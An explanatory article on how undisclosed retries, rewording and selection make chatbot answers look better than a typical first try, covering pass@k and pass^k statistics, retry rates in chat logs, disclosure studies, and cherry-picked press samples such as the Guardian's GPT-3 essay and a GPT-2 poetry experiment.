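# How much of a chatbot's apparent first-try quality comes from undisclosed retries and rewording

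## What a first try is and how success over several attempts is counted

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a computer program that replies to text a person types, called the prompt. It writes the reply using a large language model, a statistical model of text with a very large number of values set during training. People pass chatbot answers on to others as screenshots on social media, poems, software or exhibits in lawsuits. The reader usually sees one prompt and one reply, and cannot tell whether the person sent that prompt once or twenty times, or tried other wordings first.

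The same prompt can produce a poor answer one time and a good one the next. Someone who keeps the good answer and presents it as the first leads readers to overestimate what they would get themselves. Measuring that overestimate requires counting attempts. An attempt is one prompt sent and one answer received, with no correction in between, and a first try is the first attempt at a task. A follow-up message such as "shorter, please" starts a new attempt, because the person has already seen an answer and reacted to it.

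### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-service program has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of option i is

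exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the option's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draw can stray from the favourite. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Two runs would then agree on the very first token only 47% of the time. At T = 0.5 the favourite's share rises to 0.869. At T = 2 it falls to 0.453, and the refusal, which was a 2% event, becomes an 8% one.

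Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows two runs of an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and can search files and run commands. The agent had to add a function to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent then looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

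Both of those runs had the temperature at zero. In principle that setting removes the randomness, since the program always takes the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the last digit of a long sum can change with the order of addition. On a busy server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the last digit determines which one the program picks. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that the main cause is varying server load, which changes how many requests are processed together. The company also demonstrated a remedy on one small model.

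A reader who copies a prompt from a screenshot may copy only part of the text the model received. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this text may also include stored memories, retrieved documents, hidden instructions and a list of available tools, any of which can differ between two people or two days. The company may also have changed the model.

### Four ways a shown answer can beat a typical one

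Resampling is sending the same prompt again to get a different answer. If each attempt starts in a fresh conversation, the fifth answer is on average no better than the first. Any improvement comes from selection, which is choosing the answer to show. The size of the improvement depends on the verifier, which is whatever is used to distinguish good answers from bad ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an expert.

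Some early figures from OpenAI separate the two. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a programming model 164 short problems, each with automatic tests. With one answer per problem, the best version of the model solved 37.7%. They then drew 100 answers per problem and picked one in two different ways. Picking the answer with the highest average probability per token, according to the model, solved 44.5% of the problems. Using the tests to pick solved 77.5%. A hundred draws therefore added about 40 percentage points with a near-perfect verifier and about 7 with only a rough indicator of quality. A person comparing draft poems or letters is also a verifier, but one of unknown accuracy.

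Rewording means changing the prompt after seeing an answer, in order to get a better one. Its effect is harder to assess because the new wording may suit the model better, but the model also generates a new answer, which might have succeeded even with the old wording. A user who rewords a prompt four times and likes the fifth answer will naturally credit the fifth wording, even if it made no difference. If every wording had the same 30% chance of success, at least one of the five answers would succeed 83% of the time. Testing whether a wording helps requires trying each version several times. Even trivial changes can matter. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work in which spacing, punctuation, letter case and the order of examples shifted scores substantially.

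A person may also edit an answer by hand before showing it, for example by cutting a weak stanza or correcting a figure. Resampling, rewording and selection all end with an answer the model produced, but an edited answer is partly the person's work, and a reader might never get it by resending the prompt. The formulas below don't cover editing, and a count of attempts would not reveal it.

### Internal attempts

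Even a single answer to a single prompt may be the product of several tries. Internal attempts are drafts or parallel tries that the system makes before it replies, unseen by the user. In the usual pattern, which *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning* (2025) describes, the model writes several complete solutions in parallel, or splits the problem into parts and works on them simultaneously. A second step then combines the results into one answer. Google similarly says, in a passage Willison quotes, that the Deep Think version of its Gemini model can "generate many ideas at once" and revise or combine them before replying. A program may also retry automatically or switch to a fallback when a reply arrives in the wrong format or a tool takes too long, which Hydari and Iqbal list among the sources of variation in agents.

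"First try" can therefore refer to the user's first prompt or the model's first draft. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time, and a company wraps it in software that makes five drafts and always recognises a correct one. A user who sends one prompt then gets a correct answer 83% of the time. Calling that a "first try" misleads nobody, because the next customer with the same product and settings has the same 83% chance. A user's own retries are different, because the product does not repeat them for the next customer. The hidden drafts still matter to someone comparing two models or working out what an answer costs.

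For chatbot users, then, it makes sense to count one prompt and the answer they receive as one try. Researchers who test models also have to report what the system did between the prompt and the answer.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Take a task on which an answer either succeeds or fails, and let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Researchers use three measures:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. For one task it is simply p.
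- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single task it follows that

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 0.3 chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.3) and makes five attempts (k = 5), the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or 0.168. The chance of at least one success, pass@5, is therefore 0.83, so someone who shows only the best of five attempts will have a success to show about five times out of six. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3^5, or 0.002, so someone who needs the same model to get the same task right five times in a row will almost never see that happen.

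The effect of k depends heavily on p. Chen and colleagues report their model's chance of solving three of the programming problems in a single attempt, and the other values in each row are calculated from the formula.

| Problem | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.90 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |
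| Undo a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Retrying helps little on the easy problem, where there is little room to improve, and little on the hard one unless the person makes a great many attempts. It helps most on the middle problem. The model solves that one only about once in six attempts, but it can seem to solve it reliably if someone makes twenty attempts and picks out a correct answer.

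Pass@k came out of programming research, where tests can automatically identify a correct answer. Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to letting an all-knowing judge choose the best of k answers, so it is an upper limit for tasks without such a judge. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. They argued that pass@k suits the discovery of solutions, while a business that handles customers all day needs consistency. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@k as a capability ceiling and pass^k as a reliability floor.

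Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, given the task and a fixed set-up. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, states this assumption for pass^k. Ordinary chatbot use often violates it. In a continuing conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of its input, so the second attempt may repeat the first one's mistake or benefit from the user's complaint. Rewording changes p from one attempt to the next. If the attempts stay independent, this can be handled by multiplying the separate chances of failure to get the chance that every attempt fails. Five wordings with success chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give at least one success with probability 0.85, slightly more than the 0.83 for five wordings at 0.3 each.

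### Estimating the figures from a limited number of attempts

In practice nobody knows p. A tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and wants an estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, taken from the n on record, that contain only failures. With ten attempts, three successes and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, of which C(7, 5) = 21 consist entirely of failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92.

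That is higher than the 0.83 that the simple formula gives for p = 0.3. One reason is that the groups come from a finite record. Each failure chosen leaves fewer to choose from, so the chance of an all-failure group is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083, compared with 0.168 for five fresh attempts. The other is that ten attempts are a small sample. A model whose true p is 0.3 will sometimes succeed twice in ten, which gives an estimate of 0.78, and sometimes four times, which gives 0.98. The average estimate over all possible results of ten attempts, weighted by their probability, exactly matches the formula's 0.83, so the estimator is unbiased.

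Putting the observed rate c/n straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues prove and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm. Here it gives 0.83, which looks better only because this sample happened to match the true rate. Over all possible sets of ten attempts, it averages 0.76. For pass^k, the matching unbiased estimate, from Yao and colleagues, is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the example it is zero because there are only three successes and k is five.

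Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that a record with no successes gives a pass@k estimate of zero for every k but does not prove that success is impossible. According to an old rule of thumb, if all n attempts fail, the true success rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/n. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply this rule to 128 failed attempts and get an upper limit of about 2.3%. Ten failed attempts would give a much higher limit, 30%.

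### Why an average can mislead

Published scores usually cover many tasks, and two systems with the same pass@1 can gain very different amounts from retries. Suppose a test has two tasks. One system succeeds half the time on each, while another succeeds 90% of the time on the first task and 10% on the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With five attempts, the first system's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5^5 = 0.97 on each task. The second system's chance is almost 1 on the easy task but only 0.41 on the hard one, an average of 0.70. The order reverses for pass^5, which is 0.03 for the first system and 0.30 for the second, because the second has a 0.59 chance of succeeding on all five attempts at the easy task.

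When success chances vary more across problems but their average stays the same, pass@k generally falls and pass^k rises. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why, in earlier research, models given further training with automatic grading did better on one attempt but worse over many. In their reading, the training pushed some problems towards certain success and made others less likely to be solved at all.

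So nobody can work out pass@5 from a published pass@1. Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting an overall average into the formula generally gives a different quantity from computing the measure for each task and then averaging. One programming agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%. The formula would give a pass@5 of 88%, but the measured figure was 52.9%. Applying the formula to an average score tends to overestimate how much retrying helps, because real tests mix tasks that nearly always succeed with tasks that nearly always fail.

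### When quality is a matter of degree

A poem or a cover letter does not pass or fail. For such work the useful question is how much better the best of k answers is than the average one. If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, and the attempts are independent, then the expected best of k lies a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean:

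| Number of answers | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose a teacher would give a model's essays 60 marks on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A student who generates five essays and hands in the best can expect about 72 marks, and one who generates ten can expect 75. The first few retries bring most of the gain, and going from ten essays to a hundred adds only another ten marks. The gain also depends on how much the essays vary. With a standard deviation of 2, the best of five would get about 62 marks, and retrying would scarcely be worth the trouble. Chen and colleagues found the same effect with programs. For one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred, because more varied answers give a wider range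 to choose from.

These figures assume the student can tell which essay the teacher would mark highest. If the student's ranking only partly agrees with the teacher's, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the two (again assuming normal distributions). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of five is worth 0.58 standard deviations instead of 1.16, or about 66 marks.

### What a reader can infer from one good answer

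One good answer shows that the system, with whatever help it had, can produce such an answer. Sometimes that is all a reader wants to know, as with a proof, which is correct no matter how many failed attempts came before it.

An answer picked from several attempts is much weaker evidence of what the next user will get than an answer from a single attempt. Suppose a model succeeds at some task with probability p = 0.05 on each attempt. Someone who makes twenty attempts will get at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and fourteen attempts are enough for better than even odds. Now suppose a reader doesn't know whether the model's true rate is 5% or 50%. If the displayed answer came from a single attempt, success was ten times as likely under the higher rate, which is fairly strong evidence for that rate. If it was the best of twenty, success was nearly certain under the higher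 rate and 64% likely under the lower one, a ratio of about 1.6. If the person was always going to continue until something worked, the reader can conclude only that p is not zero.

The reader doesn't know the denominator for the successes shown, which is the number of attempts made or problems tried. The arithmetic is the same for problems as for attempts. A person who gives a model twenty different hard problems, once each, with a 5% chance of success on each, also has a 64% chance of at least one success, and can truthfully report it as a first try.

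Undisclosed retrying inflates the general impression of chatbots by roughly the share of people who retry, times how much they gain by it, times the share of them who don't disclose it. Suppose 40% of people make five attempts at a task with p = 0.3 and show the best, while the rest make one. The gain for those who retry is 0.83 − 0.30 = 0.53. If three-quarters of them don't disclose the retries, a reader who discounts the disclosed retries and takes everything else at face value will overestimate the first-try success rate by 0.40 × 0.53 × 0.75, or 16 percentage points. The 40% and the three-quarters are made up. The calculation also assumes that people show their failures as readily as their successes. If they don't, the overestimate is larger.

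## How often chatbot users retry, and how often they say so

Conversation logs give some idea of how many people retry. Companies and universities have collected millions of chatbot conversations, and several research teams have sorted users' messages into new requests and repeat attempts at earlier ones. Their figures for repeat attempts range from about 5% to 86%, mainly because the teams counted different things.

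### Conversations that go past the first answer

The highest figure comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude. Its AI Fluency Index, a study of how skilfully people use chatbots, found "iteration and refinement" in 85.7% of 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. The term means that the user built on earlier exchanges to improve the work instead of accepting the first response and moving on. A Claude model checked each conversation for this and ten other behaviours.

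But Anthropic selected only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded everyone who took the first answer and left. The label also covers both users who reject a draft and users who like it but want a small addition. And because each conversation gets only a yes or a no, one request for a shorter version counts the same as thirty requests.

How many people leave after one answer depends on the product and who is using it. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) started with 20.5 million sessions on Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to October 2024, of which 2.8 million, or 14%, were in English and had at least two user messages. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from students at an American university, and 61.5% of them had a follow-up. The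 students chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers asked for ones worth reflecting on, so quick questions are probably underrepresented.

Mysore and colleagues then picked out the writing sessions. Common follow-ups, such as restating the request, asking a question about the text or asking for more outputs, each appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of them. If writing sessions on Copilot were as likely as others to continue past one message, people restated their request in about 2.5% to 4% of all writing sessions, including those that ended after one answer. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the sessions the team dropped may have been in other languages.

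### Different definitions, different rates

Much of the other evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers keep the logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted WildChat messages into new requests, re-attempts and praise to train models on users' reactions. *WildReward* (2026) had a similar aim but looked only for feedback that users expressed. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how people deal with misunderstandings in WildChat and Bing Chat logs. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined when a model needs to see its own earlier answers, which required separating new requests from follow-ups. All four projects used a language model to sort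 the messages.

| Study | What counts as trying again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Same task, with feedback or a revised prompt | 26.5% of user messages |
| Jin and colleagues | Same task, with nothing new added | 4.8% of user messages |
| *WildReward* | Negative feedback, such as pointing out an error | 17% of 10,000 follow-ups |
| *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* | Concrete feedback on the previous answer | 30.5% of user turns |
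| Shaikh and colleagues | Correcting a misunderstanding or restating the request | 23% of user turns |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Starting a new session with a request from the last 30 minutes, corrected or restated | 10.7% of sessions |

The figures from Jin and colleagues include opening messages, which cannot be retries. If those are excluded, 43% of follow-ups were re-attempts. *WildReward* also used WildChat, but reports negative feedback in 17% of follow-ups.

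Some of Jin and colleagues' examples help to explain the gap. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay, got a shorter one and replied "i said 2000 + word", which is clearly a repair. Another asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more again. The researchers count the second message as a re-attempt with feedback and the third as a re-attempt without any, but this user may have just wanted sixty ideas. A third user was inventing a fictional world and asked what wearing a hood meant there, then how different social classes saw it. The researchers count that as a re-attempt too, though most readers would call it a new question. However, they also count heavily reworded requests as new, so the 40% of messages in that group must include some retries.

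Labelling is another source of error. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, treating rephrasing as a separate category from pointing out a mistake or asking for clarification. They then had the model GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in the same conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Shaikh and colleagues got better results from the same model with different categories, but they checked it on only thirty dialogues. A rate of 17% or 27% from an automatic labeller could therefore be far from the true rate, even by the researchers' own definition.

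### When a follow-up is a repair

A user who sends another message may be unhappy with the answer, curious about it or ready for the next part of the task. Mysore and colleagues found that people asked for more outputs when they wanted a choice of product names or email subjects, but also when they were writing a long script piece by piece, which isn't retrying. David Deming, a Harvard economist who studied ChatGPT logs with OpenAI, points out in a blog post that many people keep one ongoing conversation and switch between topics in it. Counting their messages would overstate how often they retry.

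Still, the students' conversations were more likely to leave the user's goal unmet when they included a follow-up (30.0%) than when they didn't (12.0%). Hard tasks probably cause both the failures and the extra messages. Most conversations with a follow-up had no reported failure. Ojewale and colleagues describe a student who sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation four out of five, while noting that about a tenth of what the model had said was wrong.

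*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Of the labels described by Deming, who worked on the paper, the closest to a retry count is user satisfaction, which a model inferred from the messages. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). This measure is shaky, since Thoughtful Technologist's critical review of the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, puts agreement between human raters on satisfaction at 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The measure also leaves out users who left without replying, whether they were satisfied or had given up.

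When a chatbot revises an answer after a user complains, someone who sees only the original request and the final answer might not think it an improvement. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges in which users seemed dissatisfied from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models. An automatic scorer compared the answers before and after each complaint. It rated the second answer higher in 58% of cases when it could see the complaint, but in 25% when it could see only the original request. The users had steered the model towards something they wanted but had not asked for at first.

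### Prompt editing at work

People who write prompts as part of their job can make far more attempts than these averages suggest. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, Desmond and Brachman (2024) examined three weeks of logs from 2023, covering 1,712 users of an internal IBM tool for writing prompts, editing them and running them on a choice of models. To study sustained editing, they looked for sessions with at least 20 prompts, at least three-quarters of which were edits of the previous prompt. They found such sessions for 330 users, so at least 19% of users had one.

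The researchers selected 57 sessions for detailed analysis. The median session lasted 39 minutes, with a median gap of 32 seconds between prompts. The sessions contained 1,523 edits, an average of 27 each, even though the researchers cut off the longest at 50. The most common kind of edit changed the wording but kept the meaning. About 11% of edits undid or repeated an earlier one, which suggests that people lost track of what had worked or were unsure what would work. People also changed a setting in 93% of the sessions, most often the choice of model, and the median session used three models.

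An answer from such a session could easily be the best of two dozen. With a 5% chance of success each time, 27 independent attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. However, some edits were not retries, because users often swapped in a different document or example, which tests whether a prompt works on new material. They also used models such as Llama 2, which are far weaker than today's, so the same staff might now need fewer edits.

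Most users of the tool did much less. About half ran fewer than 12 prompts in the three weeks, while the 20 heaviest users ran more than 300 each. Retries are also unevenly spread in ordinary chat. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found a 12% chance that a user's first turn was a repair or restatement, but a 30% chance for a turn right after another repair or restatement. Jin and colleagues found that re-attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. An average retry rate therefore combines many people who never retry with a few who retry repeatedly.

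### What the logs leave out

A retry in a new chat looks like a fresh request, so finding one requires linking a user's conversations, as Shaikh and colleagues did to get their figure of 10.7%. That figure covers only people with more than one session and excludes anyone who waited longer than half an hour. It also excludes people who took the same question to another company's chatbot, since neither company's log would contain both attempts. Retries in a new chat matter most for screenshots because the final chat shows one prompt and one good answer.

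Many chatbots also have a button that produces another answer to the same prompt. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) defines a "retry rate" as the share of responses that users regenerated at least once. Of the definitions in these studies, this is the closest to resampling. But a response regenerated ten times counts the same as one regenerated once, so the rate doesn't measure how many answers the user had to choose from.

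Even a complete chat log, such as the 20 million ChatGPT conversations at the centre of a court dispute, does not record which answer the user showed to other people or what they said about it. Anthropic includes being honest about AI's role in one's work in its list of 24 skilled behaviours, but left it out of the index because it happens outside the chat.

### Hiding the AI and hiding the attempts

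Much chatbot output reaches readers with no mention of a chatbot. In a 2025 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI at work reported hiding it or presenting its output as their own. People who expect never to be found out have a reason to keep quiet. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants placed less trust in people, including professors, analysts and managers, who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing. They trusted people least when someone else exposed the AI use.

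*Academ-AI* (2024) is a collection of about 500 academic papers with signs of undisclosed AI use. 58 of them contain the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. The authors had apparently copied the label by accident along with the answer. This shows where the text came from, but not whether anyone pressed the button.

People overrate chatbots when they are told that a chatbot wrote something but not how many attempts it took. Hiding the use of AI altogether has little of this effect, because readers credit the person with the work and, if anything, underestimate what chatbots can do. The surveys and experiments on disclosure are about whether people hide their use of AI. Someone who readily admits to using ChatGPT might still not think to mention the four answers they threw away, or see any need to.

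None of these studies measured how often people who retried told their readers so, but the logs can still be used to estimate a rough upper limit for everyday use. Suppose that 10.7% of people retry in a new chat, that an attempt at their task succeeds 30% of the time, and that nobody mentions the retries. If each of them makes two attempts, readers who take the results at face value will overestimate the success rate by 0.107 × (0.51 − 0.30), or about 2 percentage points. With five attempts each, the overestimate is about 6 points. It is probably larger for answers that people choose to publish, since someone who has spent an hour getting a good result has more reason to post it.

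### "One prompt" claims

People who sell an AI tool, teach courses on it or just want attention have a reason to understate how many prompts they used, because a video game that a model wrote from "one prompt" is more impressive than the same game after forty. People who want credit for their own skill may instead prefer to describe a long struggle with the model, and Anthropic's index counts refining an answer as a sign of competence.

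A "one prompt" claim can be true and still mislead. The person may have spent an afternoon rewording the prompt, then sent the final version in a new chat. The system may have made many internal attempts before it replied. Or the person may have been lucky. If 1,000 people each try once at a task with a 5% success rate, about 50 can truthfully post that it worked the first time, and few of the other 950 are likely to post anything.

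A link to the conversation is better evidence than a screenshot. Ojewale and colleagues collected their transcripts through ChatGPT's share links, which show a conversation's full history, whereas a screenshot can begin anywhere. But a link cannot rule out earlier attempts in other conversations. If the prompt is public, a reader can test the claim by sending it several times in fresh chats, with the same model and settings. A prompt that works half the time would fail all ten of ten tries only about once in a thousand tests.

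## Poems picked by people and poems taken at random

In 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI, The Economist and The Guardian each published text that people had selected from a language model's output, and each disclosed the selection in a different place. Critics complained that selection made the models look better than they were. Two researchers at the University of Amsterdam used poems to measure how much difference selection makes.

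### Three press samples

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user types in. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included eight samples, each labelled with the number of tries it took. The first began with two human-written sentences about a scientist who finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them as a news story, with a named biologist, quotations and a theory about the animals' origin. OpenAI labelled the story "machine-written, 10 tries". Even this chosen version mistakenly gives the unicorns four horns.

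Three of the other samples were first tries, while a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy and a rant against recycling took 25 tries each. The eight samples took 70 tries in all. If OpenAI stopped each time at the first good output, about one attempt in nine was good enough to print. But "10 tries" could mean that OpenAI printed the tenth output or the best of ten, and if it chose the best, several of the others may have been good too. OpenAI put the success rate at about 50% on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned of poor results on technical ones. The technology news site VentureBeat reported coherent text "on the first go about half of the time", but did not mention that the figure applied only to familiar topics.

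In a footnote, OpenAI said that it had hand-picked the eight samples and was therefore "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed they were not too unrepresentative. So readers knew how many attempts each prompt had taken, but not how many other prompts OpenAI had tried and left out.

The journalist Tom Standage interviewed GPT-2 for The Economist's *The World in 2020* and introduced its replies as "(unedited) answers". A link at the foot of the interview led to a Medium post in which he explained that he had chosen "the most coherent, interesting or amusing of the five responses" to each question. The software architect Brendan Dixon, in Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?* (2020), called the presentation dishonest. Standage used "unedited" to mean that he had not altered the wording of any answer, which was true, but a reader would hardly guess from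 it that he had discarded four-fifths of the answers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient. He noted that for every answer The Economist printed there were four less coherent or less funny ones, and concluded that the coherence came from the reporter and not from the system. That conclusion is too strong, because the reporter could pick a coherent answer only if the model had written one. But picking the best answer to each question can greatly improve a long piece. Suppose an interview has ten questions, and GPT-2 has a 42% chance of answering each one well. The chance that all ten first answers are good is about one in 6,000. With five answers to choose from for each question, the chance of getting ten good ones rises to about a half. Generating five complete interviews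 and printing the best would give less than one chance in a thousand. On these assumptions, a flawless interview assembled in Standage's way is decent evidence that GPT-2 could often answer a single question well, but very poor evidence that it could answer ten in a row well.

In September 2020 The Guardian ran an essay by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" People had written the instructions and an introduction for the model to continue. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out that only an editor's note beneath the text disclosed that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that the editors had combined the best parts of each. The science writer Martin Robbins compared this method to cutting lines out of a few dozen spam emails, pasting them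 together and claiming that the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. The Guardian did not publish the eight originals or list its edits.

Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, interviewed Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who had commissioned the essay. She had wanted to show the range of styles in the eight versions but thought that printing them all would be too much. She said that the newspaper had treated the text as it would a human contributor's, and that the result was representative of GPT-3's best outputs. That is a reasonable description of the upper limit of GPT-3's quality, but nothing in the headline suggested that readers were seeing its best work. Charlie Beckett, who leads a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, found it odd that the newspaper left the human role until the end, and would have liked to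 see the raw text.

Combining the best parts of eight essays can improve the result much more than choosing the best whole essay. Suppose each essay has nine paragraphs, and a reader would give each paragraph 60 marks on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the paragraphs vary independently, good and bad ones partly cancel out within an essay, so the average mark for a whole essay has a standard deviation of 10/√9, or 3.3. The best of eight whole essays would get about 65 marks, while an essay made from the best of the eight versions of each paragraph would get about 74. Real paragraphs are not interchangeable, so the true gain would be smaller, but someone who sent the Guardian's prompt once should still expect a mark nearer 60.

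### The same model with and without selection

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, mention the criticism of The Economist's interview when they explain why they studied selection. In the first of their two experiments with GPT-2, 30 people with no training in poetry wrote poems that continued two given opening lines. A smaller version of GPT-2, with extra training on the work of published poets, continued the same lines. The researchers chose ten of its poems from those that had at least one poetic feature, such as rhyme or repetition. Judges then read ten pairs, each with one human poem and one by GPT-2, and tried to tell which was which. They could earn €0.50 for a correct answer. They were right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

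The researchers had chosen the GPT-2 poems, so this result could not show how a typical one would have done, but the second experiment could. The human poems now came from professionals, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and the full version of GPT-2 wrote several continuations of the first two lines of each. Köbis and Mossink voted on the best continuation for one group of judges and drew one at random from the same set for the other. They did no further editing, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection.

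One group of 185 judges tried to identify the human-written poem in each of ten pairs, again for money. A separate group of 384 judges said which poem in each pair they liked better.

| Average out of ten pairs | GPT-2 poems chosen by the researchers | GPT-2 poems drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Human poem correctly identified | 5.37 | 6.55 |
| Human poem preferred | 6.23 | 6.69 |

Guessing would give an average of 5 correct identifications out of ten. Judges who read random poems clearly did better than that. Those who read chosen poems may have done slightly better, but guessing alone would produce a score that far from 5 about 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for their score, calculated from the published figures, is about 5.0 to 5.8. Selection cut the judges' advantage over guessing by roughly three-quarters, from 1.55 correct answers to 0.37. A random GPT-2 poem passed as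 the professional's 34.5% of the time, and a chosen one 46.3%. A reader who took the chosen poems as typical would overestimate the model's success rate by about 12 percentage points.

The effect on preference was weaker. The GPT-2 poem won an average of 3.31 of ten comparisons when the researchers drew it at random and 3.77 when they chose it, so the judges preferred the professional poem both times. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech readers, describes the differences in both quality ratings and identification as small. That description is fair for preference, where the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap in identification is twice as large, at 0.62. Judges could usually identify the GPT-2 poem when it was drawn at random but mostly could not when it was chosen.

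The full title of Köbis and Mossink's paper announces evidence that "people cannot differentiate AI-generated from human-written poetry". In the second experiment, this held only for the poems that the researchers had picked. (One sentence in the results section swaps the two groups, but the figures, the abstract and the discussion all agree that judges did better with random poems.)

The paper does not state how many continuations the researchers chose from, although this is the one experiment designed to measure selection. The result therefore cannot show how much more a user would gain from twenty tries than from five. Choosing from quite different numbers of poems could produce the same improvement. If quality follows a bell curve, someone whose taste exactly matches the readers' raises quality by 0.56 standard deviations by choosing the better of two poems. Someone whose taste correlates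 with the readers' at only 0.22 would need to choose the best of a hundred to raise it by about the same amount.

Ten pairs of poems is also a small sample. The random draws could have been unusually weak, or the researchers unusually good at picking. The difference remained in a statistical analysis that allowed for some judges being sharper and some pairs being easier. However, the two groups usually saw different GPT-2 poems in each pair, so the analysis could not fully separate the effect of selection from chance differences between the poems. Köbis and Mossink suggest that future studies let other participants choose the poems, which would also be closer to what ordinary users do.

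The judges who could name the professional poets identified the human poems more often. Recognizing the poets would keep scores above 5 even if the imitation were perfect, but it should have helped both groups about equally.

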